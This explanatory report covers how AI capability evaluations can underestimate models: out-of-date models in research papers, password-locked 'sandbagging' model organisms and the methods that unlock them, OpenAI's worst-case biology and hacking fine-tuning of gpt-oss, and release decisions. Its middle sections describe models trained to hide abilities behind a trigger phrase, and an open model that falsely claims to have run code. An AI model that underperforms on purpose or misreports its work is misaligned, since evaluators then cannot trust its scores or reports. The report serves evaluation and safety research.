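Testers who train a helpful-only version of a model, meant not to refuse requests, should check that the training worked. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta tested some models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests, so it is unclear how much of their ability the test measured. The extra training could also damage a model's skills. Testers can check for this by comparing the helpful-only version with the original on harmless subjects, where it should do at least as well. In a separate test by Bowen and colleagues, open Llama 3 models kept their accuracy on chemistry questions after training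 that greatly reduced their refusals.

Testing the ordinary version, which can refuse requests, still helps show how well the safeguards work. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, independent evaluators mostly had access only to that version. A low score may support a claim that the safeguards are effective, but it is weak evidence for an inability argument unless the evaluators report refusals separately.

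### Older models and missing settings in published research

People may also look to academic research to learn what AI can't do, but the models tested are often out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other applied fields. They found 112,303 candidate papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 in a large database, of which 18,574 qualified.

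The researchers used a language model to record, from titles and abstracts, which models each paper tested and how it described its conclusions. They also gave it the full text of 4,766 papers. Two people coded a smaller sample, and the researchers used 231 of those papers to check and correct the language model's output.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind each paper was by comparing the best model in it with the best one available when the test took place. They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. The best available models improved by roughly 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months behind.

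That figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave a date. For the others, the researchers assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. The median gap was 14.8 points if they assumed no delay and 3.8 if they assumed a year. Among 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points, or between three and four months of progress. These papers may be unusually careful, but the true gap could well be smaller than the headline figure.

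The audit's findings about wording and missing details depend less on dates:

- An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, instead of the models tested.
- Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts said whether it was on.
- Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools said whether the model had any.
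- In 2025 and the first months of 2026, 995 of 12,643 papers had GPT-3.5 or something older as their best model. (Many said only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.)

The audit covers both positive and negative results about AI capabilities. The models tested in papers with negative conclusions were not significantly further behind the latest models than those in papers with positive conclusions, so there is no sign that researchers who report failures pick especially old models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, and some of the failures might persist with the latest models and better elicitation.

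Negative results go out of date faster than positive ones. If an old model could do a task, a newer one probably can too, but an old model's failure may be weak evidence about its successors. If a paper reports such a failure as a fact about "AI" without identifying the model tested, readers lack the information they need to judge whether it still holds.

Several modest handicaps can also combine into a large one. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the model keeps only 39% of its performance. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine downgrades lower a model's score on a coding benchmark from about 81% to 10%. Their figures are a rough guide, because they measured only three of the downgrades directly on that benchmark, and each of those three also involved a change of model.

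AI companies are less likely to test an outdated model, since they usually want to know about the one they are about to release. But they also often fail to report the test conditions. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources on the benchmarks in their study, including companies' announcements and reports, research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not state a token budget, 28 did not say how many answers the model could submit, and 34 did not say how many runs it had at each task. When a source doesn't state the token budget, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

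## Tuning experiments on capabilities hidden on purpose

Even with a large token budget and good tools, a model may not show an ability until testers fine-tune it. If it still scores low afterward, it may lack the ability, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out. Researchers can't measure how often fine-tuning fails on ordinary models, because nobody knows how well those models could have done. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural cases in which prompting had missed an ability, so they created more cases by hiding abilities on purpose.

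They built their password-locked models in three steps:

1. They collected strong answers to a set of problems. For most tasks these came from a capable model that they had first fine-tuned to do the task well. For multiple-choice questions they used the correct answers.
2. They collected weak answers from another model, usually a much smaller one. They had trained it to imitate the strong answers, so that it made a real attempt at each problem.
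3. They trained a fresh copy of the capable model on both sets. Strong answers followed prompts that contained the password, and weak answers followed prompts that didn't.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. The prompt contained a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples, presumably so that the model would not respond to just any added sentence.

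The researchers then tried to restore the strong performance without using the password. Since they could check the model's score with the password, they knew how much there was to recover. A simple measure of success is

recovery = (score after tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a locked model scores 10%, or 50% with the password, and tuning raises it to 46%, recovery is 90%.

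### What the 2024 experiments found

The models with hidden abilities were 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek and Mistral, which are tiny by current standards. Greenblatt and colleagues used 10% of the problems in each task to train the weak model, 40% to lock the abilities and 30% to try to recover them. They held out the last 20% for testing, but they chose how long to train by looking at test scores, which probably inflates the results a little.

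| Task | Problems | Tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Near-full recovery from very few examples |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Near-full recovery from very few examples |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | Fast improvement, but a gap remained |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 15,439 | Most of the gap closed after a few hundred examples |

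For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance if the model trained on it hundreds of times. Tuning on 512 examples was not much better than tuning on four. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is only one letter, which gives the model little information about how to behave and is easy to memorize.

When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often well below their own performance with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The same problem could arise with human demonstrators if a model's hidden skill exceeds theirs.

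A correct demonstration can also be hard for a model to imitate. This seems to be why, on the code-explanation task, tuning on reference explanations left the model short of its performance with the password. Tuning on the strong model's own explanations closed nearly all of the gap, but a tester facing an ordinary model would not have such explanations.

Testers who have no good demonstrations but can recognize a good answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. In one version, the researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining code. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked behavior imitated a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the subject.

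Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model produces. If 1% of attempts succeed, a round of 640 contains about six successes. If one in 100,000 succeeds, all 50 rounds together will probably contain none. Tuning the model first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped, because it then succeeded more often when reinforcement learning began.

### Tuning inside and outside the locked tasks

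The tuning data in these experiments resembled the tasks on which the researchers had hidden the ability. Real testers can't count on that resemblance, because they have demonstrations for some tasks and want to know about others. The experiments that matter most for coverage are therefore the ones that tuned a model on some tasks and tested it on different ones.

The *locked distribution* is the range of tasks on which the model was trained to give weak answers without the password. The *tuning distribution* is the range of tasks from which the tester takes demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues first drew the tuning data from only one part of the locked distribution. For example, they tuned the model on 512 algebra demonstrations and tested it on geometry and number problems. They also split the mathematics problems by difficulty and MMLU by subject. Finally, they hid both coding and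 mathematics ability in the same model to see whether tuning on one would recover the other.

Tuning on examples from one domain usually recovered hidden capabilities in others. Recovery was complete across the areas of mathematics and generally close to what examples from the whole range of domains achieved. On MMLU, it varied with the subject that supplied the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to prevent this carryover in some models by giving each domain its own password, but it still occurred. However, those locks were of lower quality, with a smaller difference between the scores with and without the password.

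One explanation is that the model learned a single general rule, to answer badly unless the password is in the prompt. Any demonstration of a good answer without the password contradicts that rule, so training on it weakens the rule on every task.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried tuning on data from outside the locked distribution. They left one category of problems out of the locking and tuned the model on demonstrations from that category. The main text reports that this "isn't very effective", but the appendix reports that the model needed about as many examples as an ordinary locked model. These descriptions may be compatible, because the lock had spread to the omitted category. The model answered badly there too, so demonstrations from that category worked no better than demonstrations from a locked one.

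*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer test. In an exercise led by AISI, one team hid abilities in versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and another team tried to find them. One locked model, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, while another, Oak, did so only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

| | Cedar (locked on many tasks) | Oak (locked on hacking only) |
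|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of the tested task | Score rose above its level with the password | Hacking score rose by about 35 points |
| One demonstration of a different task | Strong gains, with one exception | Almost no gain |

A single worked answer to a difficult science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points. For Oak, a reasoning example raised the reasoning score by 7 points but did not change the hacking score. Oak scored about 8 points below the original Llama model on reasoning with or without the password, so that gain probably had little to do with the password lock. The team looking for hidden abilities tuned Oak on coding and reasoning, saw no improvement in hacking and wrongly judged it harmless. Taylor and colleagues think that tuning on other tasks did not improve Oak's hacking because Oak underperformed so selectively.

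The exception for Cedar was noughts and crosses. The opponent always played the same way, so the model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Tuning on this demonstration raised the score on the game but barely raised scores on the other tasks. A demonstration that a model can copy without using the underlying skill is therefore poor tuning data, even if the score on that task rises sharply.

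Testers can't know in advance which of a model's abilities are hidden, or how widely, so they should take demonstrations from every task family in the suite and keep other tasks in each family for measurement. In a suite of 20 families, one good demonstration from each would probably have been enough to reveal Oak's hacking ability, while 20 demonstrations of ordinary coding might well have failed to reveal it. Judging by the MMLU results, families of multiple-choice questions would need many more examples.

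Training a model not to refuse requests is not a substitute. When Taylor and colleagues tried this on both locked models, refusals fell to nearly zero but scores on most tasks got worse, so a helpful-only model can still score below what it is capable of.

Oak's results also show that the "known answer" in these experiments is only a minimum. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, while tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270%. Tuning had brought out or taught something that the password had not. Some models with nothing hidden also improved, by about 10 points in two cases, so a rise after tuning does not prove that anyone had suppressed the ability.

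### Harder locks

After 2024, researchers built locks that were meant to be harder to remove. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, added a method called circuit breaking, which trains the model to change its internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning could still recover abilities in that study, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs without retraining it, failed on the circuit-broken models. Code-writing ability was the hardest to recover, and only fine-tuning worked.

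In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found a form of steering that did work on ordinary password locks. They found the direction in which a model's internal activity differed between good and bad answers, then set the activity along that direction to its level during good answers. Across 11 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning.

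A direction found using school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. But each way of hiding an ability needed its own direction, whether the model underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Testers who try a method on only one kind of hidden ability may therefore overestimate how well it works on others. The experiments also used the password to obtain good answers for comparison, and a real tester would need another source for them.

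*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), by the same team, reports that a change at a single layer of the network restored performance in 28 of 33 runs on the other kinds of lock, but no single-layer change worked on circuit-broken models. The researchers unlocked those models by inserting stored traces of the password into the network's memory of the prompt. This shows that the ability was still there, but testers who don't have the password can't use this method.

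A November 2026 study found that ordinary fine-tuning can fail even on a plain password lock. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested two password-locked and two circuit-broken Mistral models of the kind used in *The Elicitation Game*. They compared standard methods with their own, which trains only a few selected attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

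| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

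On the password-locked models, five solved examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning. So the ability was not especially well hidden, and the tuning was more likely the problem. The study's main comparison, on other models, used only four demonstrations. If the researchers used as few here, the result fits the 2024 finding that multiple-choice questions need hundreds of demonstrations. The demonstrations also came from MMLU, whereas *The Elicitation Game* had built its locked models around WMDP, so the tuning data may not have covered everything that was locked. Results for full fine-tuning on the locked base model had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs.

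No method in the table did best on all four models. A tester who relied on full fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both password-locked models, and one who relied on solved examples would have underestimated the circuit-broken base model. It seems safer to try several methods and use the highest score.

### Whether natural cases behave the same way

In these experiments, a model's abilities are deliberately hidden behind a password. An ordinary model may instead fail to show an ability because good answers were rare in its training data, or because the skill depends on combining things it learned separately. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why their results might not apply to such cases.

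The most serious limitation concerns *salience*, or how readily good answers come to the model. A password-locked model has trained on thousands of good answers to the task being tested. Even without the password, it may be so close to producing a good answer that one demonstration is enough to elicit it. In a natural case, good answers may not be so readily available. Reinforcement learning might also work less well there, because the weak answers in the experiments imitated strong ones and so gave it something to build on.

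The researchers tested part of this concern with very small models, of 18 million parameters, that they trained from scratch. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers, and the weak answers left out half of the 32 functions. Some models learned the task fully before the researchers locked it. Others learned the strong and weak behavior together from the start, so they had never been good at the task without the password. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, though still only a small number. This is somewhat reassuring, but the task is much simpler than planning a cyberattack.

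In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt argue that the comparison could mislead in either direction. Natural cases might be easier, because general training in helpfulness already carries over well to subjects it did not cover. They might also be harder, because good answers are less salient. A model that deliberately underperformed might influence how training changed it, which a password-locked model does not do.

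There is a little evidence from models in which nobody hid anything. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that occasionally claims to have run code when it has not. It had taken a large search to find prompts that trigger this behavior. When the researchers tuned 5% of the trainable weights on examples of such claims, the behavior reached 64% of the level it reached when they tuned all the trainable weights. For two behaviors that the search had never found, the figure was zero. The difference disappeared when they tuned all the trainable weights, because the model could then learn any of the three behaviors.

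Researchers had planted hidden behaviors in seven other models, and tuning these models on examples from a related topic was enough to reveal a difference from the original model. But all these experiments tested habits rather than skills. Any large model can write an angry reply, whether or not it tends to, so the results don't show that a few examples would bring out a naturally occurring hidden ability to break into a network.

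When a natural model improves after tuning, it is also unclear whether the tuning brought out an old ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information the model absorbs. To calculate this, researchers take the model's error on each example just before it trains on that example, subtract the final model's average error on new examples, and add up the differences.

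Suppose a model starts by guessing on four-option questions, so it lacks two bits of information per answer. If it has a hidden ability and answers nearly perfectly after ten examples, it has absorbed at most about 20 bits. A model that improves steadily over 2,000 examples has absorbed about 2,000 bits, which looks much more like learning something new. Donoway and colleagues support the idea with proofs and toy models. The measure can't reveal a hidden ability if the tuning fails to bring it out.

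## Tuning for hazardous domains when the true ceiling is unknown

If an ordinary model's score barely moves after tuning, the model may have reached its limit, or the tuning data may not have covered the skills that would have helped. Testers can compare a password-locked model's score with a known best score, but they have no such score for an ordinary model.

OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download this model's weights and train it further, so tests of the released version could not show what an attacker might turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tuned copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and then tested them. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget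 in the millions of dollars, but not the ability to build such a model from scratch.

The main comparison for the tuned copies was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" capability threshold. Overall, the tuned copies scored lower. Whether that supports an inability argument depends largely on how well the tuning data covered what an attacker would want to teach the model.

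### Where the gains in biology came from

The biology data combined question sets, exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols, and web-browsing tasks. Scores rose on many of the tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fewer refusals and to the browsing tool.

Refusals mattered most on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Most of the other tests use harmless proxy tasks that the released model seldom refused, so removing refusals could not have raised those scores much.

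Browsing lets the model look up facts during the test that it may never have learned, so a higher score with browsing reflects what the model and the internet can do together. That is the right thing to measure if the attacker will also have internet access.

Protocol debugging is the best place to look for an effect of the domain data. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at this, so OpenAI built extra data for it, using o3 to put errors into existing protocols and training the model to find them. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, had asked for tuning data closer to ProtocolQA, which it considered especially important because o3 had already passed the expert baselines on the other three biology tests.

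OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested, including the one tuned with the targeted data, scored below even the median expert's 42% on the free-text version of ProtocolQA, and that none reached the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench.

This is decent evidence that these exercises could not bring gpt-oss up to expert level, but weaker evidence that no data could. In the exercises, the model had to spot an error in a protocol, whereas ProtocolQA requires a fix. o3 also came up with the errors, and it scores below the experts on both tests. TroubleshootingBench concentrates on hands-on technique, and o3 may rarely have come up with errors of that kind.

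The final biology model combined fewer refusals, browsing training and domain data, so its score alone does not show how much each change contributed. The study also gives results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps isolate that effect. Separating the effects completely would take eight versions, one for each combination of the three changes. Comparing them would also show whether the changes depend on each other. For example, the domain data might help only once the model has stopped refusing.

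The model might also have lacked knowledge that tuning did not supply. OpenAI had cut several biology-related data sets by about half before the original training. Yet after OpenAI trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not get quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they also list missing knowledge as a limitation and say that restoring the filtered documents might help more than their tuning did. Halving the data sets is a weak test of whether missing knowledge lowers scores, since the remaining half may contain most of the same facts.

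### The small gain in hacking

For hacking, OpenAI tuned the model on 264 contest challenges in cryptography, forensics, web application attacks and several other categories. These challenges were at high-school or college level, or had no assigned difficulty. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training.

The tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting the model choose among several possible next actions. None of these methods added more than four points.

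Wallace and colleagues calculated the margins of error by resampling each model's attempts at the same challenges, so the margins would be wider for a claim about professional challenges in general. They run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they are 90% intervals, although the paper labels them 95%. The zeros on the networks are a floor effect, so they can't show whether tuning helped.

Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, made little difference on the hacking tasks. The original model never refused these tasks. The tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

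Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for the model's weakness. They fitted this curve to the share of professional challenges solved within *k* attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the success rate of a single attempt, and *α* reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. With *p* at 30%, for example, four independent attempts would solve about 75% of the challenges, but with *α* at 0.5 it would take about 15. For the real model, the researchers estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

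They call the estimate naive. The formula assumes that the share of challenges solved approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, so it cannot account for challenges that the model will never solve. If a fifth of the challenges were beyond the model, the true curve would level off at 80%, and reaching 75% could take far more than 367 attempts.

### A real limit or missing skills

The gain may have been small because gpt-oss was already close to its limit. It had been trained extensively on coding and other tasks before the experiment, and several different methods of improving it all had little effect. If the model had much unused hacking ability, at least one of those methods would probably have brought some of it out.

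The other explanation is that the tuning data did not cover the right skills. Wallace and colleagues say that their data was fairly small and its coverage incomplete, with many cryptography challenges but no real-world "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. All 264 tasks were contest challenges, so the tuning gave the model little practice at moving through a network. A low score on the simulated networks is therefore not very surprising.

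The failures the researchers saw don't fit neatly with either explanation. Most were general problems with working as an agent. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, underused hints and gave up on promising approaches. These problems may well be a real limit of gpt-oss with the simple agent software OpenAI used. But better software could track time or make the model return to an abandoned idea, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate software has improved results elsewhere. An attacker who fixed these problems might get further without new hacking data.

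Some additional experiments would help to tell a limit from a gap in the data:

| Experiment | Result that suggests a limit | Result that suggests missing skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tune on 33, 66, 132 and 264 challenges, testing each version on the professional set | The score levels off early | The score is still rising at 264 |
| Leave one category, such as web attacks, out of the tuning data and test on it | Including the category makes no difference | The score rises only when the data includes the category |
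| Add practice on simulated networks, then test on different networks | No progress, even counted in steps | The model gets further |
| Test on new challenges as easy as the training ones | No gain on these either | A gain here but not on professional challenges |
| Tune a stronger model on the same data | The stronger model improves | The stronger model does not improve either |

No single row would be conclusive. A learning curve that levels off on data rich in cryptography shows only that more cryptography would not help, so testers would still need to add practice on networks. If a model fails to improve on new, easy challenges, the training itself might have gone wrong. Keeping one whole skill out of both the tuning data and the design of the agent software would also help testers estimate what tuning does for skills that nobody thought to include.

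METR and the other reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI carried out two of METR's six proposals for additional tests. METR had also asked for plots of score against computing used in both biology and hacking, and says OpenAI provided them for one test of practical biology knowledge. Taking the most popular of several answers did not raise the score on that test.

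### Tuning data near the test and far from it

It is hard to say how similar a cryptography puzzle is to an attack on a network. Biology has a ready-made scale for how closely species are related, because taxonomists group species into genera and genera into families. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used this scale in the BioRiskEval test suite to measure how far the effects of tuning reach (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*).

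The researchers studied Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. As a safety measure, its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The researchers tuned the model on some of the excluded viruses and measured its perplexity on others they had held out. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a sequence, so lower is better.

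In two cases they held out one species and tuned the model on other species of the same genus. Both times, perplexity on the held-out species soon fell to the model's level on harmless sequences of a kind it had originally been trained on. In two other cases they held out a whole genus and tuned on the rest of its family. Perplexity fell by about 20% in one case but stayed above the level for harmless sequences, and it did not change significantly in the other.

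Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the two held-out genera gave different results despite being at the same taxonomic distance. Predicting a sequence also falls far short of designing a dangerous virus, and Wei and colleagues stress that their results do not show that the model poses a real-world threat.

Still, the experiment illustrates a problem with inferring inability from failed tuning. Testers who had tried only the case in which nothing changed might have concluded that the model could not learn to predict viruses from the held-out genus. But the tuning may have failed because the data were too distantly related to the test viruses. Sequences from the genus itself might have worked quickly, as closely related sequences did in the species experiments.

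A tester's tuning data should be at least as close to the hazardous task as anything an attacker could get. If that data would be too dangerous to collect or use, the tester can measure how quickly the gains from tuning shrink as test tasks become less like the tuning data. For hacking, the tester could hold out single challenges, then a whole category, then everything that involves a network, and report the gain on each held-out set. If tuning helps a lot on similar tasks but not at all on distant ones, a low score on a distant task is weak evidence that the model can't do it. The lack of exactly matching data is less worrying if tuning helps about equally at every distance.

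### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Tuning can *elicit* an ability the model already had, or *teach* a new one by supplying knowledge or skill the model lacked. Removing refusals is close to pure elicitation. Training Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had excluded from its original training data looks more like teaching, although the model may have drawn on what it had learned from other organisms.

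Gains from elicitation often spread more widely than gains from teaching. In many of the password-locked models, a few demonstrations in one subject restored performance in others, but learning about one group of viruses helps with another only to the extent that they are similar. Testers can therefore look at how broadly performance improves, as well as how quickly. Broad improvement suggests elicitation, while improvement confined to the topics in the data suggests teaching.

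Neither sign is certain, since a model can also learn a simple trick from a few examples. To help check, testers could tune an earlier or smaller model, which they are fairly confident lacks the ability, on the same data. If it improves just as much, both models are probably learning the ability from the data. If only the newer model improves, it probably already had some of the ability, though it might just be a faster learner.

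For a model with downloadable weights, hidden and missing abilities both matter, and the difficulty of teaching the missing ones becomes part of the safety argument. An attacker might bring out a hidden ability in an afternoon, while teaching a missing one could require data that few people can assemble. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so they see their result as closer to an upper bound on what a novice could achieve. An expert attacker might assemble better data than they did.

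Models with the same modest final score can pose different risks. Suppose two models reach 30% on a hacking test after tuning. One jumped there after ten examples and stayed flat, while the other climbed slowly over 5,000 and was still rising. The first is more worrying if an attacker has only ten examples, and the second if the attacker can collect another 5,000. Testers should therefore publish the whole learning curve.

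### Overlap between tuning and test data

A model can also score higher after tuning because the tuning data contained the answers. Suppose it gets 20 of 100 test questions right before tuning, and the tuning data contains 25 of the 100. If the model memorizes those 25 and learns nothing else, it will still get 20% of the other 75 right, or 15 questions. Its score doubles to 40% without any improvement in its ability.

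Copied questions are only the most obvious kind of overlap. Tuning data may contain the same question in different words, or questions written by the same people in the same style. A model with a browser may find a published solution during the test.

This mistake can weaken a safety argument even though it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Testers may take the higher score as proof that their tuning worked, and then put too much trust in a zero on another test, where the model had no answers to memorize and the tuning may have done nothing.

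OpenAI did not score the tuned hacking model on the high-school and college challenges, because the model had trained on them. It removed challenges from its validation benchmark that also appeared in its other sets. It blocked websites with solutions, pages containing a challenge's answer, and most pages containing a challenge's name, and it saw no cheating through the browser. For biology, it added TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online. Wei and colleagues similarly removed sequences with no genus label from one of their tuning sets, since some might have belonged to the held-out genus.

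The biology study still had a milder form of overlap. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific helped OpenAI create a set of tuning data and a test, both on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Nothing suggests that the tuning data contained the test's questions, which OpenAI has never published. But a shared source could make the two unusually similar, and the tacit knowledge test was the only one of OpenAI's own biology tests on which the tuned model beat o3. The margin was one point, which may just be noise.

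If testers avoid overlap by removing everything that resembles the test from the tuning data, the model may get too little relevant practice for tuning to work. The best tuning data exercises the same skills as the test on different problems, and testers can check this by also scoring the model on problems from a third source.

### Finding gaps before tuning

A gap in the tuning data is cheaper to fix before training than after it. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, offer a tool for finding gaps called GoalCover. It works in four stages:

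1. A language model asks the user questions about the goal and divides it into separate subgoals.
2. Another model rates how well each training example supports each subgoal, from 0 to 1, and explains the rating.
3. For subgoals with a low average, the tool collects the explanations for low ratings and summarizes what seems to be missing.
4. It recommends what data to add, and can generate new examples.

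To test the tool, the researchers removed certain kinds of example from medical, legal and coding data. In one case, they removed the bills that mentioned money from a set of legal summaries. In each case, the affected subgoal's rating fell the most. They report that ratings for the affected subgoals fell by 25.6% on average, compared with 2.1% for the others, but the six falls they list average about 32%, with one of 91% accounting for much of that.

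The result shows that the ratings depend on the content of the data, but it is weak evidence about whether a model trained on the data would lack the skill. A second experiment provides more direct evidence because it scored a trained model. Selecting training examples with GoalCover raised the model's score for summarizing financial reports from 3.77 to 4.12 out of 5, using fewer than half as many examples. Adding generated examples raised it to 4.20. These scores, like the ratings, came from a language model.

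Averages are a questionable measure of coverage. When the researchers removed the bills about money, the average rating for healthcare terms rose by 21%, although nobody had added any healthcare examples. Ten perfect examples of a skill among 264 hacking challenges would give an average of only about 0.04 if the others were irrelevant, yet ten might be enough to elicit a hidden ability. The number of good examples for each subgoal would be a more useful measure when testing hazardous capabilities.

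Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did not try the tool on hazardous subjects, and they warn that it relies on a single AI judge that may be unreliable in specialized fields. It also can't find a gap in a skill that is missing from the list of subgoals. A list based on a test blueprint would have exposed the missing zero-days and network practice in OpenAI's hacking data, but OpenAI's researchers already knew about the zero-days, and their difficulty was getting suitable examples.

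### Newer open-weight models

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported this kind of worst-case tuning before release. They also cite many recent studies in which the content of the tuning data strongly affected how well harmful tuning worked, and say there is no general understanding yet of which tuning set-ups a test has to include.

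The results for gpt-oss are weak evidence about current models. By April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had beaten every expert score on SecureBio's question-based biology tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in both biology and hacking. Those models are closed, but open models have also improved. TechInformed reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, whereas gpt-oss could not complete even the easier of OpenAI's networks without hints.

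A worst-case study of a newer model might also need to focus less on removing refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Training such a model not to refuse would add little to its score, so a worst-case estimate would depend almost entirely on domain data, tools and agent software.

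## How developers have used low scores in release decisions

Companies publish most of their test results in system cards and risk reports, which also explain, in varying detail, how the scores led to a decision. Since 2025, the leading developers have often added safeguards because a score was too high to be reassuring, even when it did not prove the model was dangerous.

### Safeguards as a precaution

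Anthropic created its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons such as pandemic pathogens. In May 2025 it applied them for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had this ability. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). In one trial, the model improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic thought this was low enough for the risk to be acceptable but too high to rule the ability out. Anthropic later said that, because of the model's better test results, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help such people develop a weapon.

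OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, while saying in the system card that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Under this rule, an ambiguous score is enough reason to turn the safeguards on, and a developer needs a convincingly low score only if it wants to leave them off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 without them, because it judged that Sonnet 4 was still below the threshold. The inability argument therefore mattered more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4.

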